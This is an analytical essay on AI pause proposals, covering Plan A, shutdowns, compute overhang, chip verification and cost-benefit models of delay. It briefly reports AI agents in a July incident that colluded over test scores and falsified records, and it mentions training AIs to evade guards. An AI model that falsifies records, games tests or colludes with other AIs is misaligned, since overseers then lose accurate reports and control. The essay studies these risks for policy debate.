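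People also disagree about whether AI will become useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. One participant in the discussion of *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* argues that AI has improved faster at programming and mathematics than at covert sabotage. Another expects AI to become dangerous before it speeds up research much, and replies that the harmlessness of current systems is little evidence that systems able to double the speed of alignment research would be harmless too. July's agents were skilled at engineering and also organised themselves and falsified records, which is some evidence for the second view, though they made little effort to hide from people.

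### What extra time is worth

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could raise the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

Amodei thinks that question had no good answer in 2023. AI then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying its alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from that year, similarly objected that a pause would confine researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI policy writer, wrote in *We're not ready* that he would have paused anyway if it were up to him.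 He thought even decades might not be enough to prepare.

Amodei now regards current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believes that if companies had another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

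Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Longer delays require more cooperation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that a leading company could spare two to nine months for safety work, the American government could secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation could provide ten. The many years Lifland wants would therefore require China's cooperation, though Amodei's year or two might not.

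A later guest of Patel's answered his question more concretely. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their trained systems and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down without risking falling behind if their own models became dangerous. This security work doesn't depend on a breakthrough in alignment. Christiano is less hopeful about alignment, and gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

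Sceptics of a pause also argue that safety research depends on building new systems and seeing how they behave in the real world. This argument is stronger against a shutdown than against a halt at human-expert level, which would leave billions of copies in use, generating evidence. A halt would still deprive researchers of more capable systems to study. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* accepts that progress might require such systems, but points out that hardly anyone has worked on the theory of alignment. If research stalled, governments could end the pause and raise capability slowly.

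Supporters of a short pause would start it when AI can do all the work that safety requires, which is close to a halt at human-expert level. They would limit only general capability, so businesses could keep adopting AI. Without a pause, people might have a few months with such systems, with about 7 percent of effort going to alignment. A two-year pause with 70 percent of effort on alignment would provide about ten times as much time and ten times the share of effort. Supporters put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 30 percent and guess that such a pause would cut it by a third to a half.

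Delay has a downside, because more advanced AI might save lives. The same calculation treats each year of delay as equivalent to the deaths of 0.5 percent of humanity, and a takeover as equivalent to the deaths of 60 percent. A two-year pause is therefore equivalent to the deaths of 1 percent of humanity. This table gives the benefit of a pause in the same unit for different assumptions.

| Chance of takeover without a pause | Pause cuts it by a tenth | By a third | By half |
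|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 15% | 0.9% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 1.8% | 6% | 9% |

On the supporters' own figures, the benefit of a pause is six to nine times the harm from delay. If the chance of takeover were only 5 percent, the benefit would equal the harm if the pause cut that chance by a third. The estimate of harm may also be too high, since the figure of about 0.75 percent of people dying each year includes deaths from all causes, and expert-level AI could keep improving medicine during the pause. The least well-supported number is the reduction in risk. It assumes that much more work on a problem usually helps, which is less certain when nobody can reliably tell whether the work succeeded.

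A pause might even make alignment harder. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the AI research group Anima Labs, argues that treating AIs as something to contain would push them to see humans as opponents, and that this relationship would be very hard to repair. The July agents' reasoning was about test scores and helping one another, so the incident provides little evidence for antra's claim. Still, Plan A would spend years training some AIs to evade guards and others to catch them, and developers would have to keep those habits from spreading.

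Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. He does not break this down by cause, and says other people have different numbers. He is much more pessimistic overall and expects that humanity will not solve these problems in time, partly because he thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen.

He accepts a risk of that size because he fears that a stricter shutdown would collapse, perhaps after an election, before alignment is solved. If a collapse would lead to a race with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, a shutdown that is perfectly safe while it lasts is safer than Plan A only if its chance of collapse is below 30 percent.

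## Whether a halt can hold while computing power grows

Plan A would restrain AI capability while the world built far more chips. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. A government that broke the agreement could use those chips to race to superintelligence. Capability could also gradually exceed the limit even if every government complied, because researchers would keep learning how to get more out of the same chips.

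### How capability could pass the limit

Researchers regularly find ways to train an equally capable system with less compute, for example by choosing better training data. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision, the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold fall each year. Suppose that for the systems a halt would ban, it falls threefold a year. After five years, a banned result needs

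1 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 1/243

of the original compute. If chip performance per dollar also kept rising by 49 percent a year, a training run that once cost $1 billion would cost about $560,000. Governments can watch the few companies able to spend a billion dollars on one project, but not everyone who could raise half a million.

A halt would probably slow this trend. Researchers test new methods by training systems with them, and a halt would forbid the largest tests. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario guessed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Companies would also pay for less research if they couldn't use the results. But the effect of banning large experiments is still uncertain, and *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of ideas for further research, includes it as an open question. Expert-level AIs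 could also do an enormous amount of research on algorithms unless the agreement forbade it.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Compute needed after five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 1/243 | 1/59,049 |
| Half that pace | 1/16 | 1/243 |
| A tenth of that pace | 1/1.7 | 1/3 |

Another commenter on the announcement doubts that regulators could do better than the result in the middle row. Plan S, the scenario's shutdown option, assumes that a strict ban and a taboo among computer scientists would achieve at least the result in the bottom row.

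A company can also improve results without training anything, by using more compute on each answer. The system can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the company could use 98 times as much compute on every question after five years. It could then train a smaller system to give the same answers immediately, which is called distillation. The AI Futures Project wants better ways to limit what a hidden project could gain by distilling permitted AI systems.

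Better software tools, such as a memory or a way for copies to divide up work, can also raise performance. One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thinks current AI may already be skilled enough to design better tools for itself, or even a better successor. Another replies that tools can't replace training, because an AI that plays chess badly won't become a strong player by reading its own notes. If the second is right, tools can improve a fixed system only up to a point. Even then, a regulator would have to test each system with the best tools and a generous budget, and repeat the test whenever the tools improved or the budget grew.

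### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is the compute built up during a halt that would make AI progress faster if the halt ended. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson combines this with an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

speed-up = 5^n, where n is the number of tenfold increases in compute

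That works out to 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. The factor of five is uncertain. The AI Futures Project elsewhere gives a best guess of six, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The next table shows how long an explosion would last after a collapse if it would have taken a year in 2030.

| Collapse in | Factor of 3.5 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
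| 2033 | 30 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 2040 | 2.4 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |

The bottom row is hard to believe because more compute doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for results, as a commenter on Davidson's essay points out. But even if waiting stretched an explosion to ten weeks, governments would have very little time to understand it and respond.

During a halt, the number of banned algorithms would grow along with the supply of chips. Plan A lets researchers invent new algorithms as long as they publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could use all the banned algorithms at once. Many more countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each might race because it feared that another was about to start one.

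Defenders of Plan A reply that alignment knowledge would have grown too. A fast explosion is less dangerous if people know how to align the AIs it produces, and anyone who understands the danger can choose not to go at full speed. This reply is much stronger for a collapse in 2040 than for one in 2033. In the scenario, AI doesn't reach top-expert level until 2035, so a collapse in 2033 would come after the first 100-fold increase in compute but before the main alignment effort had begun.

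How much the overhang matters also depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson writes that if a race in 2030 were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster race later couldn't be much worse. If the risk were 10 percent because a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could remove that protection.

Davidson leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved too dangerous, governments could add chips later, whereas getting rid of valuable chips would be much harder. With less compute, however, developers might need efficient but unreadable systems sooner, and better algorithms, unlike data centres, could leak to hidden projects. The AI Futures Project considers a similar variant one of about five plans that compete with its own.

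### Finding hidden chips

Plan A relies on inspectors being able to find AI chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 United Nations brief, calls compute one of the most promising things to check, because advanced AI needs so much of it. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would put auditors in those factories, trace existing chips through customer records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, it would cost a few billion dollars at first and then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

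*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also finds workable ways to check an AI agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-controlled weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology whose inputs include compute, chip factories and talent. This objection applies better to researchers and their ideas than to chips and factories, which inspectors can count and would count under Plan A.

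Alexander reports that inspectors could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of that computing power is used for AI research.

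Smugglers have already moved chips on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The gap between the high and low estimates is more than twice the size of the covert project in the scenario. Inspectors working inside China would know more than outside researchers do now, but their initial records would be very incomplete.

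A covert project this small would struggle to catch up, because it would have 1/200 of the compute the world had been using for AI research. If each tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, a 200-fold cut slows it about 60-fold. Plan A estimates a smaller slowdown, with the project taking somewhat more than a decade to do what a race would have done in about a year. Published research would speed up the covert project.

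Algorithmic progress could be decisive for a covert project. If algorithms improved threefold a year, 500,000 chips would do as much after five years as 100 million did at the start. At half that pace, it would take almost ten years. By this rough calculation, Plan A's estimate holds only if governments at least halve the pace of algorithmic progress. One commenter expects most chips to fail after about five years, and a covert project might be unable to replace them.

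Sudden breakthroughs are harder to plan for. One reader calculates that if AI ran as efficiently as the human brain, 1.5 million H100s could support more than a million brain-sized minds. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that such leaps have rarely happened with far less compute than the leading systems use, but would worry more if much more effort went into looking for them under Plan A. Billions of expert-level AIs could supply that effort unless the rules barred them from such research.

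The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit by signing honestly too, and would risk losing it if inspectors found the project. The better reason to cheat is fear that the other side is already cheating. The authors expect that by 2040 reliable lie detectors will settle whether it is, but nobody has built one yet.

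### What publishing the research would do

Plan A proposes making all AI research public, partly in the hope of weakening the incentive to race, since no company could profit from keeping a discovery secret. Romeo Dean, a co-author, later conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

Regulators might find a halt difficult to enforce. A commenter on the announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a way to make its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but standard tests don't show it, and the paper leaves out too much for them to be sure. By the time American officials have raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. No single step looks worth a diplomatic crisis, so the limit loosens a little each time.

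Publication is also irreversible. Anyone can download and modify existing open models, and another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post worries that new techniques could make those models dangerous. Secrecy has worked for some military technology, and one reader wants AI research classified, as the United States has classified work on radar and nuclear weapons. Under this proposal, American and Chinese officials would watch each other's laboratories. But if those laboratories found a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret. If the research were published, everyone would at least know that the limit had become easier to break.

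### Data centres built for destruction

To stop a country that cheats from using the overhang, Plan A puts new data centres where the rival can destroy them. The United States builds nearly all of its centres in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so each could bomb the other's chips without attacking its homeland. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

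The locations alone raise problems. Mongolia's power grid has a capacity of about 2 gigawatts, but Plan A's chips would need hundreds, so the United States would have to build a power industry there as well. Canadian voters might refuse to host thousands of Chinese data centres that other countries plan to bomb in an emergency.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work even with the data centres in place. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and by then an explosion could be over, or the cheat could have copied its new system elsewhere. The cheat could also disable the shutdown mechanism in advance and send troops to defend the sites.

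His main worry is that the other side would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects the other to strike back, but Plan A depends on a country attacking despite that expectation. The attacker would also have to destroy its rival's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the data centres quickly, and it would lose its own in return. By the late 2030s, chip factories and robots would make up most of both economies.

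China would have a particular reason not to carry out the threat. In the scenario, it has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, safe from destruction, and the United States holds 80 percent of these while China holds 8 percent. Carrying out the threat would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. Ordinary people would lose income too, because Plan A pays citizens a dividend tied to the amount of compute.

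In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman raises the opposite danger, that a country might attack too readily. A government that expected to lose its data centres could strike first or seize the sites, and a false alarm could set off the destruction. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but a false alarm much more dangerous. Withholding the "continue" messages is a milder option, since a government could turn the chips back on after a mistake, but it works only if nobody has tampered with the chips.

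### Stopping earlier, with fewer chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose stopping before AI can automate its own research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their draft sets limits on the total number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train a system:

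- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, it needs neither.

These limits are strict. The Chinese system DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10^15 useful calculations a second, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

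The limits would soon weaken as training came to need less computing power. If the amount needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a training run just under 10^22 FLOP could match today's best run at 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, and inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Existing AI would stay in use. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, hurt financial markets and create some risk of authoritarian rule.

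Plan S is similar, but lets chip factories expand slowly under regulation. A commenter on Plan A's announcement thinks this is a mistake, because several decades of cheaper chips would make any later race much faster. The commenter would instead shrink the stock of chips and ban research into better ones.

Another reader would go further and dismantle chip production. Governments would destroy many of the chips, the factories and the machines that print the finest circuits, and disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The reader expects that if the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, leaving time to negotiate a new agreement. The reader also thinks Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the one from dismantling chip production, since investors couldn't know how long Plan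 A's initial pause would last. If so, Plan A avoids less of the political pain than it appears to.

One scenario author replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project would matter more under it. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is negligible when legal companies have billions, but could support the most powerful AI project on Earth if those companies have almost none. The reader countered that a hidden AI would then have no robot factories or large data centres to take over. It would have to build them where spies could see, and governments willing to destroy their own chip industries would probably bomb it.

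| Proposal | Economic growth | If the deal collapses | Hidden projects | Political weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Very fast if its forecasts are right | Up to 10,000 times the compute of 2030, unless rivals destroy it | Far behind legal systems, but can copy published methods | Governments must be willing to destroy their own wealth |
| Scher and colleagues | Limited to what existing AI can do | Depends on how many chips countries keep making | Fewer new methods to copy | Few new benefits to win support |
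| Plan S | Much slower than Plan A | More compute than at the start, if factories keep expanding | Could overtake the frozen legal systems | No agreed time to restart |
| Dismantling | Slowest, with a crash at the start | Rebuilding takes 10 to 20 years | Could lead the world, but with little industry to use | Large immediate losses |

Plan A offers people more than dismantling does while it lasts but leaves them in more danger if it fails, so the choice between the two depends heavily on how long international agreements survive. Alexander cites the main American–Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which held for barely two years. He concludes that governments should get what they need from a halt within a decade or two. The supporter of dismantling concludes instead that governments should do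 something whose effects will outlast the treaty.

### Whether waiting makes a halt harder

Some supporters of a pause want it as soon as possible because they expect a pause at human level to be harder. AI that can do most mental work will earn far more money than today's systems, so companies will lobby harder against limits. Their leaders will be sure to lose something by stopping, while the danger of continuing will be uncertain, so they will be tempted to believe it is small. More capable AI would also help people evade a pause, since one person with a good enough system might do research that now takes a team.

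Companies would have less financial reason to oppose a halt than a shutdown, because they could go on selling expert-level AI and would give up only the extra profit from something smarter. They might earn more without paying for ever larger training runs. But investors who had bought shares in the hope of superintelligence would still object, and each company would fear that a rival was secretly continuing.

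Many people already dislike AI, and mass unemployment could create enough political pressure to keep a halt in place despite the lobbyists. But a halt at human-expert level wouldn't give anyone their job back, because companies could keep replacing workers with the systems they already had. Angry voters would have more reason to demand a shutdown, or a ban on using AI for certain jobs, than a halt. Plan A's dividend might calm them, but it would also give them a reason to oppose any later cut in compute.

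Waiting has one clear advantage for enforcement because better AI could help catch cheats. It could examine data centres without revealing companies' secrets, or make lie detection reliable. An earlier halt needs less of this help because fewer chips exist and fewer people could misuse them. MIRI's team thinks its proposed agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but that further advances could make it less effective.

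Governments could also agree now on what would trigger a halt later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests choosing warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extreme pandemic. People who expect no such disaster could accept the deal as readily as those who do. The blogger TheZvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since AI companies have already passed many supposed red lines. Unemployment is also a poor trigger for a halt at expert level. Employers might take years to adopt AI, so it could pass that level while most people still had jobs.

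Nate Soares favours Plan S and doubts that Plan A's alignment research would succeed, but he sees some value in trying Plan A first. If people were unusually competent and lucky, they might notice the warning signs and switch to a shutdown. A shutdown would still have to be possible under Plan A, and it becomes harder as the number of chips in the world grows.

### A halt that never ends

Critics of a pause also fear that it would become permanent. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA fairly quickly, but other moratoriums have become law. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, then made the suspension part of a complete phase-out. Nobody has a test that could prove an advanced AI safe, so a government that required proof might never allow development to resume. Compute overhang makes this worse, because each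 extra year of chip production makes lifting the halt more frightening.

The AI Futures Project is more worried that a halt will collapse too soon. Plan A's halt has no fixed end, but the goal is to hand some decisions to trustworthy AIs around 2040. A halt could also last a long time in countries that obey the law but fail elsewhere, bringing both the harm of delay and the danger of a race.

The other fear is that enforcement would be oppressive, and this becomes more serious as training needs less computing power. Suppose governments start by inspecting groups of 16 H100s and lower the limit as algorithms improve, to keep uninspected computers from becoming more dangerous. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, governments would have to inspect every H100 after two and a half years. After five years, the limit would be about one-fifteenth of an H100, roughly the power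 of a gaming graphics card, which would give inspectors a reason to look inside millions of homes.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks Plan A already goes too far. He considers it well intentioned but argues that it violates the spirit of the US constitution's protections for speech and privacy and is "a recipe for authoritarianism". TheZvi replies that restricting AI chips is nothing like the dictatorships of the 20th century, and that critics who accept the danger from superintelligence should propose something better. Buterin notes that some kinds of pause concentrate power more than others. Under Plan A, any of a few powers could trigger a worldwide loss of compute, but it would lose its own compute too. He prefers this to letting a few governments cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves.

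These replies are fairly convincing while a dangerous system needs a huge data centre, because inspectors can then leave ordinary people alone, but much less so once it needs only a gaming card. Alexander accepts that preventing such systems entirely might then take authoritarian measures, which is one reason he opposes a halt lasting many decades.

Slower research would postpone the problem. If research moved at a tenth of the assumed pace, it would be 25 years before governments needed to inspect single H100s. But slowing it that much might mean forbidding scientists to publish or discuss some ideas. One of the scenario's authors objects that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though they are open to the restrictions if political support appears and someone can reduce that harm. A long halt would probably have to restrict either what researchers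 may say or what computers people may own, and the faster algorithms improve, the sooner governments would face that choice.

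## What continuing past human-expert level offers and risks

Without a halt, governments would not need to police research papers or gaming computers. Developers would keep raising AI capability past human-expert level, and AI would do more and more of the research. Supporters of continuing hope for cures and faster economic growth, or fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. Critics fear that developers will lose control of what they build.

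### How fast AI is improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how fast a leading company is improving its models. Over 11 weeks, METR's team studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade.

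Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single score, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also used internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

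METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October. If so, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI made its progress about two-thirds faster. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures could be right, because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

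In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company was less cautious, putting its central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

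### From automated research to superintelligence

At Anthropic, AI still mainly helps people do research, although employees described early signs of it working more independently. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), makes a faster projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year if trends in the company's data continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

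Automated research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. That depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research, and on how much more work the next generation takes:

time for next generation = time for last generation × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in research speed)

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and every generation doubles the speed of research. If each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next three take about nine, seven and five months, and the first five take three years in total. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the next three take 15, 19 and 23 months, and the first five take more than eight years. METR's data can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they come from a period when people still directed most of the work.

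### What many experts could not provide

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, claims that nearly all the benefits people want from AI are available without superintelligence. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, replies that stopping AI means stopping most future growth. Barnett's argument is much stronger against a shutdown than against a halt at human-expert level, because copies of the AI and robots could keep multiplying during such a halt. His argument would matter more in a very long halt, if growth came to depend on discoveries that no number of human-level researchers could make.

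The benefit people mention most is medicine. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. That may not require superintelligence. In a 2024 essay he described the AI he had in mind as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which sounds a lot like a large population of expert-level copies.

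How much a superintelligence would speed up drug development beyond what expert-level AI could do depends partly on how long clinical trials take. Suppose a new drug takes ten years of research and eight years of trials. If copies of an expert-level AI cut the research to one year, patients would get the drug after nine years. A superintelligence that did the research in a week would save only about one more year. But if it could also predict the drug's effects so well that regulators accepted two years of trials, patients would get the drug after about two years instead of nine.

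In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to develop therapies that restore old people to youthful health. Nobody knows whether expert-level researchers could do the same with enough time. If they could, a halt would delay the therapies, but if they couldn't, everyone who died of old age during it would lose what might have been a very long life.

Superintelligence might also protect a country from its rivals, but much of this benefit depends on the rivals not having it. If the United States and China both halt, neither needs superintelligence to defend itself against the other's. Bostrom hopes it could also help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, which would be valuable whichever country was ahead.

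### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Charles Jones, the economist who later studied weak links with Tonetti, built a simple model of this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses three main quantities:

- g is the yearly growth in consumption that AI brings, which he sets at 10 percent.
- δ is the chance each year that AI kills everyone. He tries 1 and 2 percent, and says he made both numbers up.
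- γ is risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed.

Society should continue as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is roughly 6. With δ at 1 percent, a year of continuing costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and brings 10 percent growth. As people get richer, they have more to lose, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

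| Risk aversion (γ) | Years to continue | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

With δ at 2 percent, the yearly cost is 12 percent, and society should stop immediately in all three cases. A small change in δ, whose true value nobody knows, can therefore cut the recommended period of rapid growth from 40 years to zero.

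Poorer people should be more willing to gamble. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to continue for about five years even if δ were 2 percent. But the formula fails for the very poor, because it absurdly implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year.

Jones compares risky AI with an economy that has no such AI. But if a halt at human-expert level already brings fast growth, continuing gains only the extra growth. Suppose the economy grows by 5 percent a year during a halt and by 10 percent without one. Continuing then adds five percentage points, less than the cost of 6 percent, so society should halt immediately even if δ is 1 percent.

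### When a halt already brings growth

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk. It also allows for longer lives and for a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With γ at 2, Jones finds that society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, and up to 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. Infinite consumption is worth only slightly more than fast growth because well-being has an upper limit.

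Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. If successful AI halves the death rate as well as providing infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises to 30 percent. The value of extra years of life has no such ceiling in the model, so a society can weigh lives saved directly against lives at risk.

The same model can compare continuing with a halt. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare under a halt ÷ welfare if continuing succeeds)

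With γ at 2 and Jones's other settings,

welfare = 7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate. The next table applies this to a choice between a safe, permanent halt and a gamble on infinite consumption.

| Growth during the halt | Death rate stays the same either way | Both options halve the death rate | Only continuing halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 30% |
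| 5% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 28% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 27% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 26% |

If a halt brings 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 2.4 percent. In the last column, growth during the halt hardly changes the acceptable risk. The case for continuing therefore depends much more on whether expert-level AI can extend people's lives than on how rich it can make them.

Two other assumptions could overturn the case for halting. If γ is close to 1, well-being has almost no ceiling, and a halt with 10 percent growth lowers the acceptable risk only from 93 to 90 percent. Jones finds it unappealing that this value of γ favours such extreme gambles, and most economists use higher values. If the halt itself had a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction, perhaps through a bioweapon or a collapse into a race, the acceptable risk from continuing would rise from 2.4 to 12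 percent.

Giving more weight to future generations can favor either halting or continuing, depending on whether AI extends lives. Jones finds that if it doesn't, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable extinction risk from a singularity from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too.

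### The cost of delay to people now alive

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase average life expectancy as long as

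(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom's initial calculation counts only the expected number of years lived. By the same arithmetic, a plan certain to kill 96 percent of people would be worthwhile if the other 4 percent lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 percent risk, and his later models allow for people who care less about distant years or dislike gambling with their lives. Even so, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

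The simple calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n))

Here p is the risk if people launch now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m is the present death rate of 1 in 40, and n is the death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If the logarithm is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

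| Risk if launched now | Safety work cuts risk 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
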